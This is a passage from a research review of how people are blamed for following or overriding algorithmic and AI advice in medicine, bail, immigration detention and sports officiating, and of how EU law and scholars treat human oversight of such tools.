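Doctors gained 1.22 points for giving the dose the AI recommended, whether or not that dose was standard. They gained 0.68 points for giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI recommended it. A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose therefore loses both advantages, a total of 1.90 points. A doctor who rejects advice to give a nonstandard dose, and gives the standard one instead, loses 1.22 points but gains 0.68, a net loss of 0.54.

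The mock jurors considered whether the care was standard, but they gave more weight to whether the doctor had followed the AI. This answered a concern among legal scholars that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts favor standard care.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The same subtraction, averaged over the two doses or the two kinds of advice, gives these differences on the seven-point scale:

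| Who judged the doctor | Gain from following the AI | Gain from giving the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| American adults, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.5 | 0.2 (not significant) |

Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American result as a replication. The pattern held, but the AI's support had only about a third of the effect it had in 2020. Attitudes to AI may have changed in the three years between the surveys, or the surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

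They also conclude that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice are equally reasonable. Their test counted two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American sample. This margin is generous, because the same Americans took off only 0.71 points for rejecting standard advice, a deduction the researchers treat as a real legal risk. The American data are compatible with a penalty of up to 0.4 points for rejecting nonstandard advice.

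Participants in both experiments judged only doctors who had AI advice, so the results can't show whether such advice makes doctors safer from lawsuits overall. The patient was also harmed in every scenario, as Tobia and colleagues point out. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may still reduce her legal risk by rejecting its advice, because a patient who recovers has little reason to sue.

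### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by the university's Michael Bernstein and his co-authors. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, in one case a brain bleed. The experiment included a radiologist who did not use AI.

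| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who agreed with the AI fared about 25 percentage points better than one who rejected its correct warning, but only six points better than one who had no AI. If the experiment's five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 260 people, so the six-point difference could be chance. A radiologist who contradicted a correct AI fared about 18 points worse than one who had no AI, and that difference is too large to be chance. The AI therefore added a serious legal risk for the radiologist and offered little protection.

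This asymmetry is hard to avoid because juries judge in hindsight. When a radiologist rightly ignores a false alarm, no patient is injured and no case reaches a jury. Juries see only the overrides that went wrong, where the AI had given the right answer.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. 75% sided with the patient when she had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she had looked once before seeing the result and again afterward. The difference was 22 points, with a plausible range of 11 to 33.

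Jurors judged the second radiologist less harshly, even though she made the same mistake twice. Her 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the first experiment, so the second reading may remove most of the penalty for contradicting the AI. Jurors may have seen the second reading as a sign of care, or as proof that she had formed her own opinion. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it changed both how many times she looked and whether she looked before seeing the AI's answer.

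Court records can't yet confirm any of this because lawsuits involving AI are new and, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes, most malpractice cases settle before trial. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has only recently received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review adds that doctors may feel trapped because they could be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected the doctor to be at fault even after trusting the machine.

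### Why judges and radiologists fare differently

Overriding correct advice hurt the radiologist much more than the judge. The radiologist's penalty was a little under half a standard deviation, while none of the judge's penalties exceeded 0.28 standard deviations.

The studies used different questions, which may explain part of this. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge, but gave a yes-or-no answer about whether the radiologist had met her duty to the patient. A participant can blame someone only mildly and still conclude that the person failed to meet a duty.

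The harm is also stronger evidence of a mistake by the radiologist than by the judge. The bleed was already on the scan, and the AI's warning suggests that a careful radiologist could have seen it. If a man the judge released drives drunk and kills someone, the algorithm's advice to imprison him looks wise. But even a risky man might just as easily have stayed sober, so the crash doesn't prove that the judge overlooked anything.

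People may also expect different things of radiologists and judges. A radiologist has to find out whether there is a bleed, and detecting it with a tool completes that task. A judge has to decide what to do with a person, and the public may not want a tool to make that decision. Researchers could test these explanations by asking the same liability question about both professions, and by varying whether the AI detects something already present or predicts a future event.

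### When observers can punish

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people affected by a decision would take something away from the person they blamed for it, which ratings don't show. In a German university laboratory, 149 people solved ten picture puzzles each and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm was programmed to perform as well as the participants in that session.

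A computer picked one of the ten answers at random. If that answer was right, a third participant received extra money. This participant could raise or lower the first person's pay by up to 40 units (€4), and chose an amount in advance for each combination of success or failure, with or without delegation.

| Outcome and available delegate | Average reward for using own answers | Average reward for delegating |
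|---|---|---|
| Success, human delegate | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| Success, machine delegate | 23.8 | 27.0 |
| Failure, human delegate | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Failure, machine delegate | 8.5 | 13.0 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine received 4.4 units more than people who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference. People who had delegated to a human received 1.0 unit more than those who had relied on themselves, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

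The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it sounds, because one significant result and one insignificant result don't show that the two differ. The published figures imply that the machine's advantage over the human delegate was 3.5 units with a standard error of about 2.7, which could easily be due to chance. The averages are also all positive, so the lighter "punishment" was a larger reward for failing.

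These participants also handed over the whole task before seeing the delegate's answers, so they had no advice to follow or override. Their choice was more like an employer's decision to automate a job than a judge's decision to accept a recommendation.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied how people punish decision-makers who have received advice. The decision-makers could keep 100 points (worth £4) and give a charity nothing, or keep 60 and give it 40. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. Then 633 Americans learned what each decision-maker had chosen and what kind of advice that person had received. These evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

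| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish, from an AI | 4.33 |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Be generous, from an AI | 6.03 |
| Be generous, from a person | 6.21 |

Selfish people were punished about a fifth less if they had followed selfish advice, and about 13% more if they had rejected generous advice, than if they had received no advice. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference.

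Evaluators nevertheless held selfish decision-makers who had followed an AI more responsible than those who had followed a person, but did not punish them more.

The leniency seems to have been partly a reward for following advice. Even people who chose generously were punished half a point more when they had ignored selfish advice than when they had followed generous advice. But selfish people were punished 1.8 points more when they had ignored generous advice than when they had followed selfish advice, so the advice also seems to have excused bad behavior.

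This result conflicts with the drunk-driving experiments, where following an algorithm did not reduce blame compared with having no advice. Differences in design may explain part of the conflict. Each of the 633 evaluators judged all ten combinations of advice and behavior, which drew attention to the advice, while each participant in the drunk-driving experiments read about only one judge. The kinds of wrongdoing also differ. Someone who acts selfishly after reading an argument for selfishness may seem to have been misled. Following an algorithm doesn't excuse a judge in the same way if people think the judge had a duty to decide independently.

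### A smaller amount but a larger share

Findings differ on whether people are seen as more or less responsible when an AI is involved. Much of this variation comes from how researchers ask the question.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people rated a driver and the car's AI assistant separately on a 200-point scale. The assistant was either active or inactive. After a crash, participants blamed the driver 28 points less if the assistant had been active, and blamed the AI 47 points more. They still blamed the driver 68 points more than the AI. When the driver avoided the crash with the assistant active, the AI received about as much credit as the driver, and more credit than the blame it received after a crash.

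In a second study, 194 people read about a crash in a car with an ordinary warning system instead of an AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. The machine's responsibility rating clearly supports this, since it rose only when the machine was an AI. The driver's rating supports it less clearly. It was 17 points lower when the ordinary system was active, compared with 28 points lower with the AI, and that difference could be chance.

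People may hold a person less responsible for a decision when an AI plays a larger role in it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) asked participants to rate a human reviewer's responsibility for a legal decision that went wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated it at 5.56 when the AI only organized documents, 4.44 when it made a recommendation that the reviewer could check and reject, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis. But the reviewer's authority shrank as the AI's role grew, so participants may have been excusing someone with less control. The score also combined blame, accountability and legal responsibility, so it doesn't show which of them fell.

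Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found in four experiments that people were assigned more responsibility when they worked with an AI than when they worked with another person. In the first, 302 people imagined approving bank loans with either an AI or a colleague, then learned that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminating against applicants. They divided responsibility between themselves and their partner on a slider from 0 to 100, and assigned themselves 47.8 points when the partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. The difference was about 10 points in two later experiments. Outside observers also assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI.

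A slider measures a share, though, and a share can rise while the amount falls:

share = own responsibility / (own responsibility + partner's responsibility).

Suppose a loan officer rates her own responsibility and her colleague's at 60 each, so her share is 50%. With an AI as her partner, she rates her own responsibility at 50 and the AI's at 30. Her share rises to 62.5%, even though she considers herself less responsible. Other studies have this problem too. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties, so giving more to the AI meant giving less to someone else.

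The studies also make different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compare a driver helped by an AI with one whose AI is inactive, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human one. Both findings can be right if any partner takes some responsibility off a person but a human partner takes more. In one of the bank experiments, participants thought the AI had less freedom to decide than a human partner would, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility.

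None of the bank scenarios described the employee following or rejecting a particular recommendation. They show that an AI is a worse scapegoat than a colleague, but not whether an employee would have been blamed more for overriding the AI than for following it.

### Feeling responsible for a real choice

The bank experiments asked people to imagine how they would feel. When people make actual choices, the difference between human and machine partners seems to disappear. According to Feier and colleagues' summary of Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictator game, people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as responsible and as guilty as those who shared it with a person. Participants in the earlier die-rolling experiment also felt they shared responsibility with an adviser to the same degree whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

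These studies do conflict, because they all compare machines with people and ask about the participant's own responsibility. The difference in stakes may explain the conflict. Someone who imagines discriminating against loan applicants may think about who should answer for it, whereas a few pence from a die roll may not prompt that thought. The bank experiments were also not preregistered, so repeating them with separate ratings and a planned analysis would be valuable.

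Having a real alternative may matter more to how responsible people feel than who their partner is. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They saw six possible actions each time, but a simulated AI blocked any it rated unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

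People who had only one action available felt much less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action also felt they had understood less and had contributed less to the crash, but they did not shift responsibility to the AI's developer.

Participants could have refused the single remaining action, but refusing would not have saved the drone, and they refused in fewer than 2% of all decisions. Being able to refuse did little to make people feel responsible when refusing could not prevent the harm. A caseworker who can reject a recommendation but has no other way to help the claimant may also feel little responsibility.

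## Do decision-makers follow or override in order to avoid blame?

Fear of blame probably explains some decisions to follow an algorithm, but researchers have inferred this from people's decisions and haven't measured the fear itself. After Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for most defendants, judges granted it about 50% more often, although the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Bail judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon afterward.

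### What changed in Kentucky in June 2011

Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency in far more cases than judges had been granting it. In the months before the law took effect, judges waived money bail in only 32% of cases, although 90% were low or moderate risk. The law recommended leniency for scores below 14, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, a period in which the points table did not change. The law, which took effect on June 8, 2011, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses. Albright excluded those offenses so that the mix of defendants would not change at the same time as the advice.

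One comparison is with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Anything else that made judges more lenient that summer, such as worry about crowded jails, should have affected these defendants too. Relative to high-risk cases, the share of lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, which is the 50% increase. The two groups had moved in parallel before the law, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check this.

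The other comparison looks at defendants just below and just above the line. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 pose almost the same risk, but only the first came with a recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because the judge also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and more of the defendants just above the line had a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to have added the other 6.2. That is an increase of about 40% relative to defendants with 14 points, 16% of whom got lenient bail.

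### Judges who had not been using the risk levels

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore. A judge who heard "moderate risk" for the first time that June received the prediction and the recommendation together, so in both comparisons their combined effect would be attributed to the recommendation alone.

To find out how often this happened, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low risk (up to 5 points) and moderate risk (6 or more). Both groups got the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so a change in the gap between them should reflect how much judges used the labels. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, so judges had probably been using the labels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

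In the other 20% of cases, the label was new. The label's full effect at the line between moderate and high risk could have been at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points, so new labels can account for at most 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of roughly 30–40% for defendants near the line.

This range allows for the labels but not for chance variation in the estimates. The estimates from before the law are noisy, and the two-point change at the lower line was not statistically significant, so the 80% figure could be far from the true value.

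A simpler and more convincing check is to look only at defendants who faced just a misdemeanor charge and had no risk factors. A judge hardly needed a label to see that they were low risk, but the rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### How less blame could lead to more releases

In Albright's model, a judge compares two costs. If she waives money bail and the defendant commits misconduct, people blame her. If she demands money, he may be unable to pay and stay in jail, which also costs her something. She waives money bail if

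p × B < q × c.

Here p is the chance of misconduct if she waives money bail, B is the blame she would get for the misconduct, q is the chance that he stays in jail if she requires it, and c is how bad his detention is for her.

Suppose B is 10, q is 0.5 and c is 1. The right side is 0.5, so she waives money bail for anyone whose risk is below 5%. Now the legislature recommends leniency. If the defendant vanishes, she can point to the recommendation, so her blame, B, falls from 10 to 6. Her threshold rises to 0.5 / 6, or about 8.3%. She now waives money bail for a defendant with a 7% risk, although she thinks he is as risky as before. Her decision doesn't change for someone with a 3% or a 12% risk.

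The model assumes that a judge escapes blame if a defendant pays the bail she set and commits a crime after release. One of Albright's examples casts doubt on this. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low money bail committed a lethal crime. Adding some blame for such cases to the model would change the thresholds, but a recommendation that reduces blame for leniency would still make the judge more lenient.

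A judge who expects an algorithm to protect them from blame could act on that belief even if it is wrong. In the drunk-driving experiments described earlier, an algorithm's support did not reduce the blame on a judge whose decision led to a death, but judges might still expect it to. A state law might also protect judges better than an algorithm alone because, as Albright told McKay, some of the blame may then go to the legislature.

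### Obedience, anchoring and norms

Albright's data cover bail decisions but not judges' fears or the public's reactions. The evidence for the blame explanation is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Judges would say this whether they wanted to deflect blame or simply felt bound by the law.

Kentucky's judges had reason to feel bound. The statute, in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, provides that if a defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall order the defendant released" without a deposit. This wording is mandatory, but the judge decides whether it applies, and could also avoid it by just saying "flight risk" to the court officer on the phone. Judges still withheld lenient bail in more than half of low- and moderate-risk cases after the law, so they didn't always treat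 it as binding. But the whole increase in lenient bail could have come from judges feeling bound in only about 15 cases out of 100.

Obedience can produce the same decisions as fear of blame. Suppose the recommendation leaves blame at 10, but demanding money bail against it causes the judge discomfort of 0.33. She then waives money bail if p × 10 is below 0.5 + 0.33, so her threshold is again 8.3%.

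The two explanations come apart only when defendants differ in their ability to pay.

| Chance of staying in jail if asked for money | Threshold with no advice | If advice cuts blame to 6 | If defying advice costs one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 9% | 15% | 12.3% |

If judges were avoiding blame, the recommendation should have raised their threshold most for people who couldn't pay. If they disliked defying the law, it should have raised the threshold equally for everyone, including people who would have paid and been released anyway.

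Some weak evidence favors obedience. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal advocacy group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, when it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Before the law, judges required money from about 69% of these defendants and 37% stayed in jail, so slightly more than half of those asked for money were not released. If judges had then waived the requirement for 15 of every hundred defendants, and those 15 were typical of the people asked for money, about eight more should have been released, not four. Judges may have mostly waived it for people who could have paid. However, this calculation combines studies of different periods, and a smaller effect on bail decisions in later years could also explain the shortfall.

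Anchoring is another possibility. A judge who hears "no money bail" during a call lasting a few minutes may start from that answer and adjust too little. High-risk cases came with no recommendation to start from, so anchoring would leave those decisions unchanged, as Albright found.

The law may also have created a norm by showing judges what the state now considered a reasonable decision. A norm of leniency toward only low- and moderate-risk defendants would fit the data as well as blame avoidance does. A general norm of leniency should have helped high-risk defendants too, but they did not benefit.

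Judges could also have learned about risk from the recommendations. They heard only risk labels, without probabilities, so a judge who had assumed that "moderate" meant dangerous might have changed her mind when the legislature recommended lenient bail for moderate-risk defendants. Albright's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that a recommendation can inform a judge only by revealing the risk level. This probably isn't the main explanation, since lenient bail also increased for people with no risk factors.

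In the April 2025 version of the paper, Albright attributes the effect to judges' reduced liability, but a later abstract refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could be blame, discomfort or effort. The data support this broader claim much better than the claim about liability.

### Why did the effect fade?

The Intercept (2020) reports that in Megan Stevenson's study of the same law, release without money bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson said judges were returning to their old ways.

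Fear of blame does not easily explain this decline, because the law was still in force in 2016 and a judge whose released defendant committed a crime could still have cited it. The decline is easier to explain if a norm weakened as the publicity died down, or if judges slowly returned to old habits. Fear of blame could explain it if judges discovered that the law protected them less than they had hoped, but nobody has shown that they did. Kentucky also replaced its risk tool in July 2013, so the decline spans two different tools.

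The effect faded even faster in a large Texas county. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that a new risk-assessment policy increased bonds requiring no money by 6.5% and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. This and the decline in Kentucky suggest that estimates from the first months after a reform do not reliably predict its permanent effect. Albright's data cover the first two years.

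### Immigration officers who lost the option to recommend release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) provides a test in the opposite direction. Since 2013, its officers have had a risk tool to help them decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases are pending. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until June 5, 2017, when ICE removed the release option. ICE also cut the rate of referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

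*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made just before and just after that date. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often once it recommended detention for nearly everyone, which suggests they had not been using it as just one opinion among many. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse the releases officers ordered.

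As in Kentucky, changing the recommendation seems to have changed decisions about real people. But ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the two effects. The drop in referrals could also have reduced releases without any change in attitudes to the tool, if supervisors released a larger share of the people referred to them than officers released on their own.

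Before the change, officers had also rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its recommendations to detain. We would expect this from people who fear blame, since only mistaken releases come to light.

We would also expect this if ICE officers were following orders, since they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent. According to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the release option to align the process with President Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". An officer who knew this might have read the new recommendation as an instruction. Trump had signed the order months before the sudden fall in June, so the order alone can't easily explain it, and the policy seems to have affected decisions through the software.

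### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

A supervisor may reverse an ICE officer's decision to release someone. Tennis umpires can also be reversed, but by a machine and in front of a crowd. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Umpires make their calls without seeing its result. If a player challenges a call, a stadium screen shows the ball's path, and the call is overturned if it was wrong.

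Tennis is a cleaner setting than a courtroom for studying how people behave when an algorithm can expose their mistakes. A ball is either in or out, and the umpire has almost no private information that could justify disagreeing with the cameras. Hawk-Eye had also recorded some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so researchers can measure umpires' accuracy the same way before and after challenges were introduced. But umpires aren't following or overriding a recommendation, so we can't learn from them why people reject advice.

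*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's tennis matches without challenges to 589 with them. Umpires called more close balls "in" once players could challenge. Before challenges, they wrongly called in about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimeters out, and that share rose by 8.6 percentage points afterward. The share of balls wrongly called out when they landed up to 20 millimeters inside the line fell by 4.1 points, although that change alone could be due to chance.

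The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is harder to correct than a wrong "in" call. An "out" call stops play, so if it is reversed, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may argue about that decision too. Reversing an "in" call usually just settles who won the point.

Umpires seem to have considered how unpleasant a correction would be, as well as how likely it was. Among balls within 100 millimeters of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of the wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of the wrong "out" calls. An umpire who dislikes all reversals equally should therefore call a ball out when it seems equally likely to be in or out. At these rates, challenges would push umpires toward "in" only if they minded the reversal of an "out" call at least 1.6 times as much as the reversal of an "in" call.

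After a challenge overturned an "out" call, umpires were also 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after an unsuccessful challenge to an "out" call. They may have been embarrassed, or they may have learned where they were misjudging the line. Almog and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. A senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

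The before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because the tournaments without challenges were mostly earlier ones. When the researchers used only tournaments with data from both periods, the overall shift toward "in" was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players appeal an umpire's ball and strike calls to an automated system. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), by Kichang Lee and co-authors, analyzes more than four million pitches since 2015 and 8,447 challenges from the first season. Under the new system, umpires' calls differed less between players of higher and lower status. Umpires may have become less willing to favor stars once a machine could expose the favoritism, though they could also have copied the automated strike zone as they learned it.

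### Why fear of blame can make decisions kinder or harsher

Fear of blame can push decision-makers toward leniency or harshness, because the advice partly determines which mistakes look inexcusable. In the bail model, advice to be lenient reduces the blame for a release that goes wrong, while advice to detain should increase that blame, since the judge ignored a warning. Albright quotes a school therapist who could not imagine letting someone go after a tool had rated the person high risk.

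| What the tool recommends | Blame if she releases him and he offends | She releases anyone with a risk below |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 8.3% |
| Nothing | 10 | 5% |
| Detention | 15 | 3.3% |

Without advice, this judge releases a defendant with a 4% risk and jails one with a 7% risk. She would jail both if advised to detain them, and release both if advised to release them.

However, a judge takes a large risk with her reputation if she ignores advice to detain someone, and almost none if she ignores advice to release them. So if decision-makers cared only about avoiding blame, they would reject lenient advice often and harsh advice rarely. ICE officers did this, and Virginia's sentencing judges also rejected lenient advice often. But the bail judges in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city did the opposite. Something else, such as a belief that jail before trial does serious harm,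 usually outweighed any fear of blame they felt.

More scrutiny can change how often decision-makers follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges around competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterward.

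This is better evidence for fear of blame than Kentucky's law provides. An approaching election doesn't change a judge's legal duties, the anchoring effect of the recommendation or the effort of overriding it, but it does make a release that goes badly more damaging to her. But this doesn't prove that she feared being blamed for ignoring the algorithm in particular. A judge who wanted to look tough would detain more high-risk defendants even without a tool, so with one she would seem to be following its advice.

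The extra detention did little to improve safety, because misconduct before trial hardly changed. Albright suggests fear of blame could also explain why bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after someone else's arrest for a violent crime.

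## Can rules and design lead people to override in the right cases?

Rules can give people the power to override an algorithm, but the measures lawmakers favor have done little to help people choose the right cases. In one experiment, explaining how an algorithm worked helped participants notice its bias but made their decisions worse. Showing them the correct answer after every round improved their decisions, though judges and recruiters rarely get such feedback.

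### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

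The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

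An older rule, Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), already gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorization by law as exceptions. When an organization relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision, according to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

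Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed a broad reform of the GDPR in November 2025. EU governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament still had to settle its own. The campaign group EDRi says in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among the governments dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22.

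Article 22 depends on whether a person takes part in the decision, and Article 14 depends on whether that person could change it. Neither sets a standard for how many bad recommendations the person should catch or how many good ones they may reject.

### Green's case against relying on the human

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that cover public-sector algorithms. For example, Canada's rules require a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if important decisions get "meaningful human review". The documents rarely include evidence that such review works, and where they discuss how people use algorithms, the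 discussion is usually skeptical.

According to Green, this leads to a second problem. Lawmakers who expect a person to catch the mistakes will permit tools they should have rejected. When a tool harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the caseworker who approved its advice.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this document, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Green doesn't want to let the algorithm decide without a caseworker, or to ban governments from using algorithms.

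Dane County's bail tool would probably fail the first stage, because the randomized trial there found no clear improvement in the judge's decisions. The second stage looks less useful. Kentucky's bail recommendations had democratic approval, since the legislature wrote them into law, but the racial gap in bail still widened afterward.

An agency can't show that people oversee a tool well until some people have used it. To address this, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the AI Act, proposed that the Act require randomized trials of human oversight as part of the checks on each high-risk system. It said that if a tool proved to be biased and people couldn't correct the bias, nobody should use the tool in that form. Article 14 of the final Act doesn't require such trials.

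Trials like this are feasible but need many cases. The published results from Dane County cover almost 1,900 cases, and a difference of one percentage point in new crimes was still too small to distinguish from chance. A small county would have to pool its cases with those of other counties.

Green's claim that human review makes officials more willing to adopt bad tools is plausible but harder to check. Researchers could test it by describing the same flawed tool to a few hundred officials, telling half of them that a person will review its advice, and asking all of them whether they would buy it.

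### The reply that oversight can work

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) defends human oversight on three grounds. A person may correct the system's errors and biases, can be held responsible for the decision when a machine can't, and can respond to circumstances with empathy. Its example of empathy is a teacher who finds out that a failing student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home.

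Corrêa and her co-authors think that naming an overseer gives victims somebody to hold responsible, while Green thinks it lets the institution escape accountability. Who is right probably depends on whether the overseer could have prevented the harm. It seems fair to blame a doctor who had time to examine the patient and ignored an obvious symptom, but much less fair to blame a caseworker who had two minutes and a score with no explanation.

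The best evidence that people can override in the right cases comes from work in which they could find out things the algorithm didn't know. Child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, and college advisers used facts about students that no database contained. But extra information isn't enough, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had it and made worse decisions than the algorithm.

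People probably also need enough time to override. The Parliament Magazine describes the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had full authority to take over but no chance to do so. Corrêa and colleagues criticize the AI Act for not limiting how long a person may be on oversight duty, and for saying too little about the organization that person works in.

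The successful cases also differ from the failures in training, workload and the kind of decision, so we can't tell from them which condition matters most. To find out, researchers would have to vary one condition at a time, for example by giving some caseworkers ten minutes per file and others two.

### What each measure could fix

People override badly, or fail to override, for different reasons, and a measure that deals with one reason may leave the others alone.

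| Measure | Cause it could address | What it doesn't provide |
|---|---|---|
| A legal power to override | Cost, if the person previously needed permission | A way to tell which advice is wrong |
| Showing how uncertain a score is | Information about the algorithm | Information about the affected person |
| Explaining the algorithm | Information, and the algorithm's prejudice if the explanation reveals it | Information about the affected person |
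| A general warning | Information about the algorithm's flaws, including prejudice | A way to tell which advice is wrong |
| Feedback on outcomes | Information about one's own mistakes | Outcomes for people who were jailed or rejected |
| Training | Information and the decision-maker's own prejudice | Time or authority |
| Monitoring overrides | The decision-maker's own prejudice and careless overrides | Relief from cost and blame, which it may increase |

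### An admissions office with two scores

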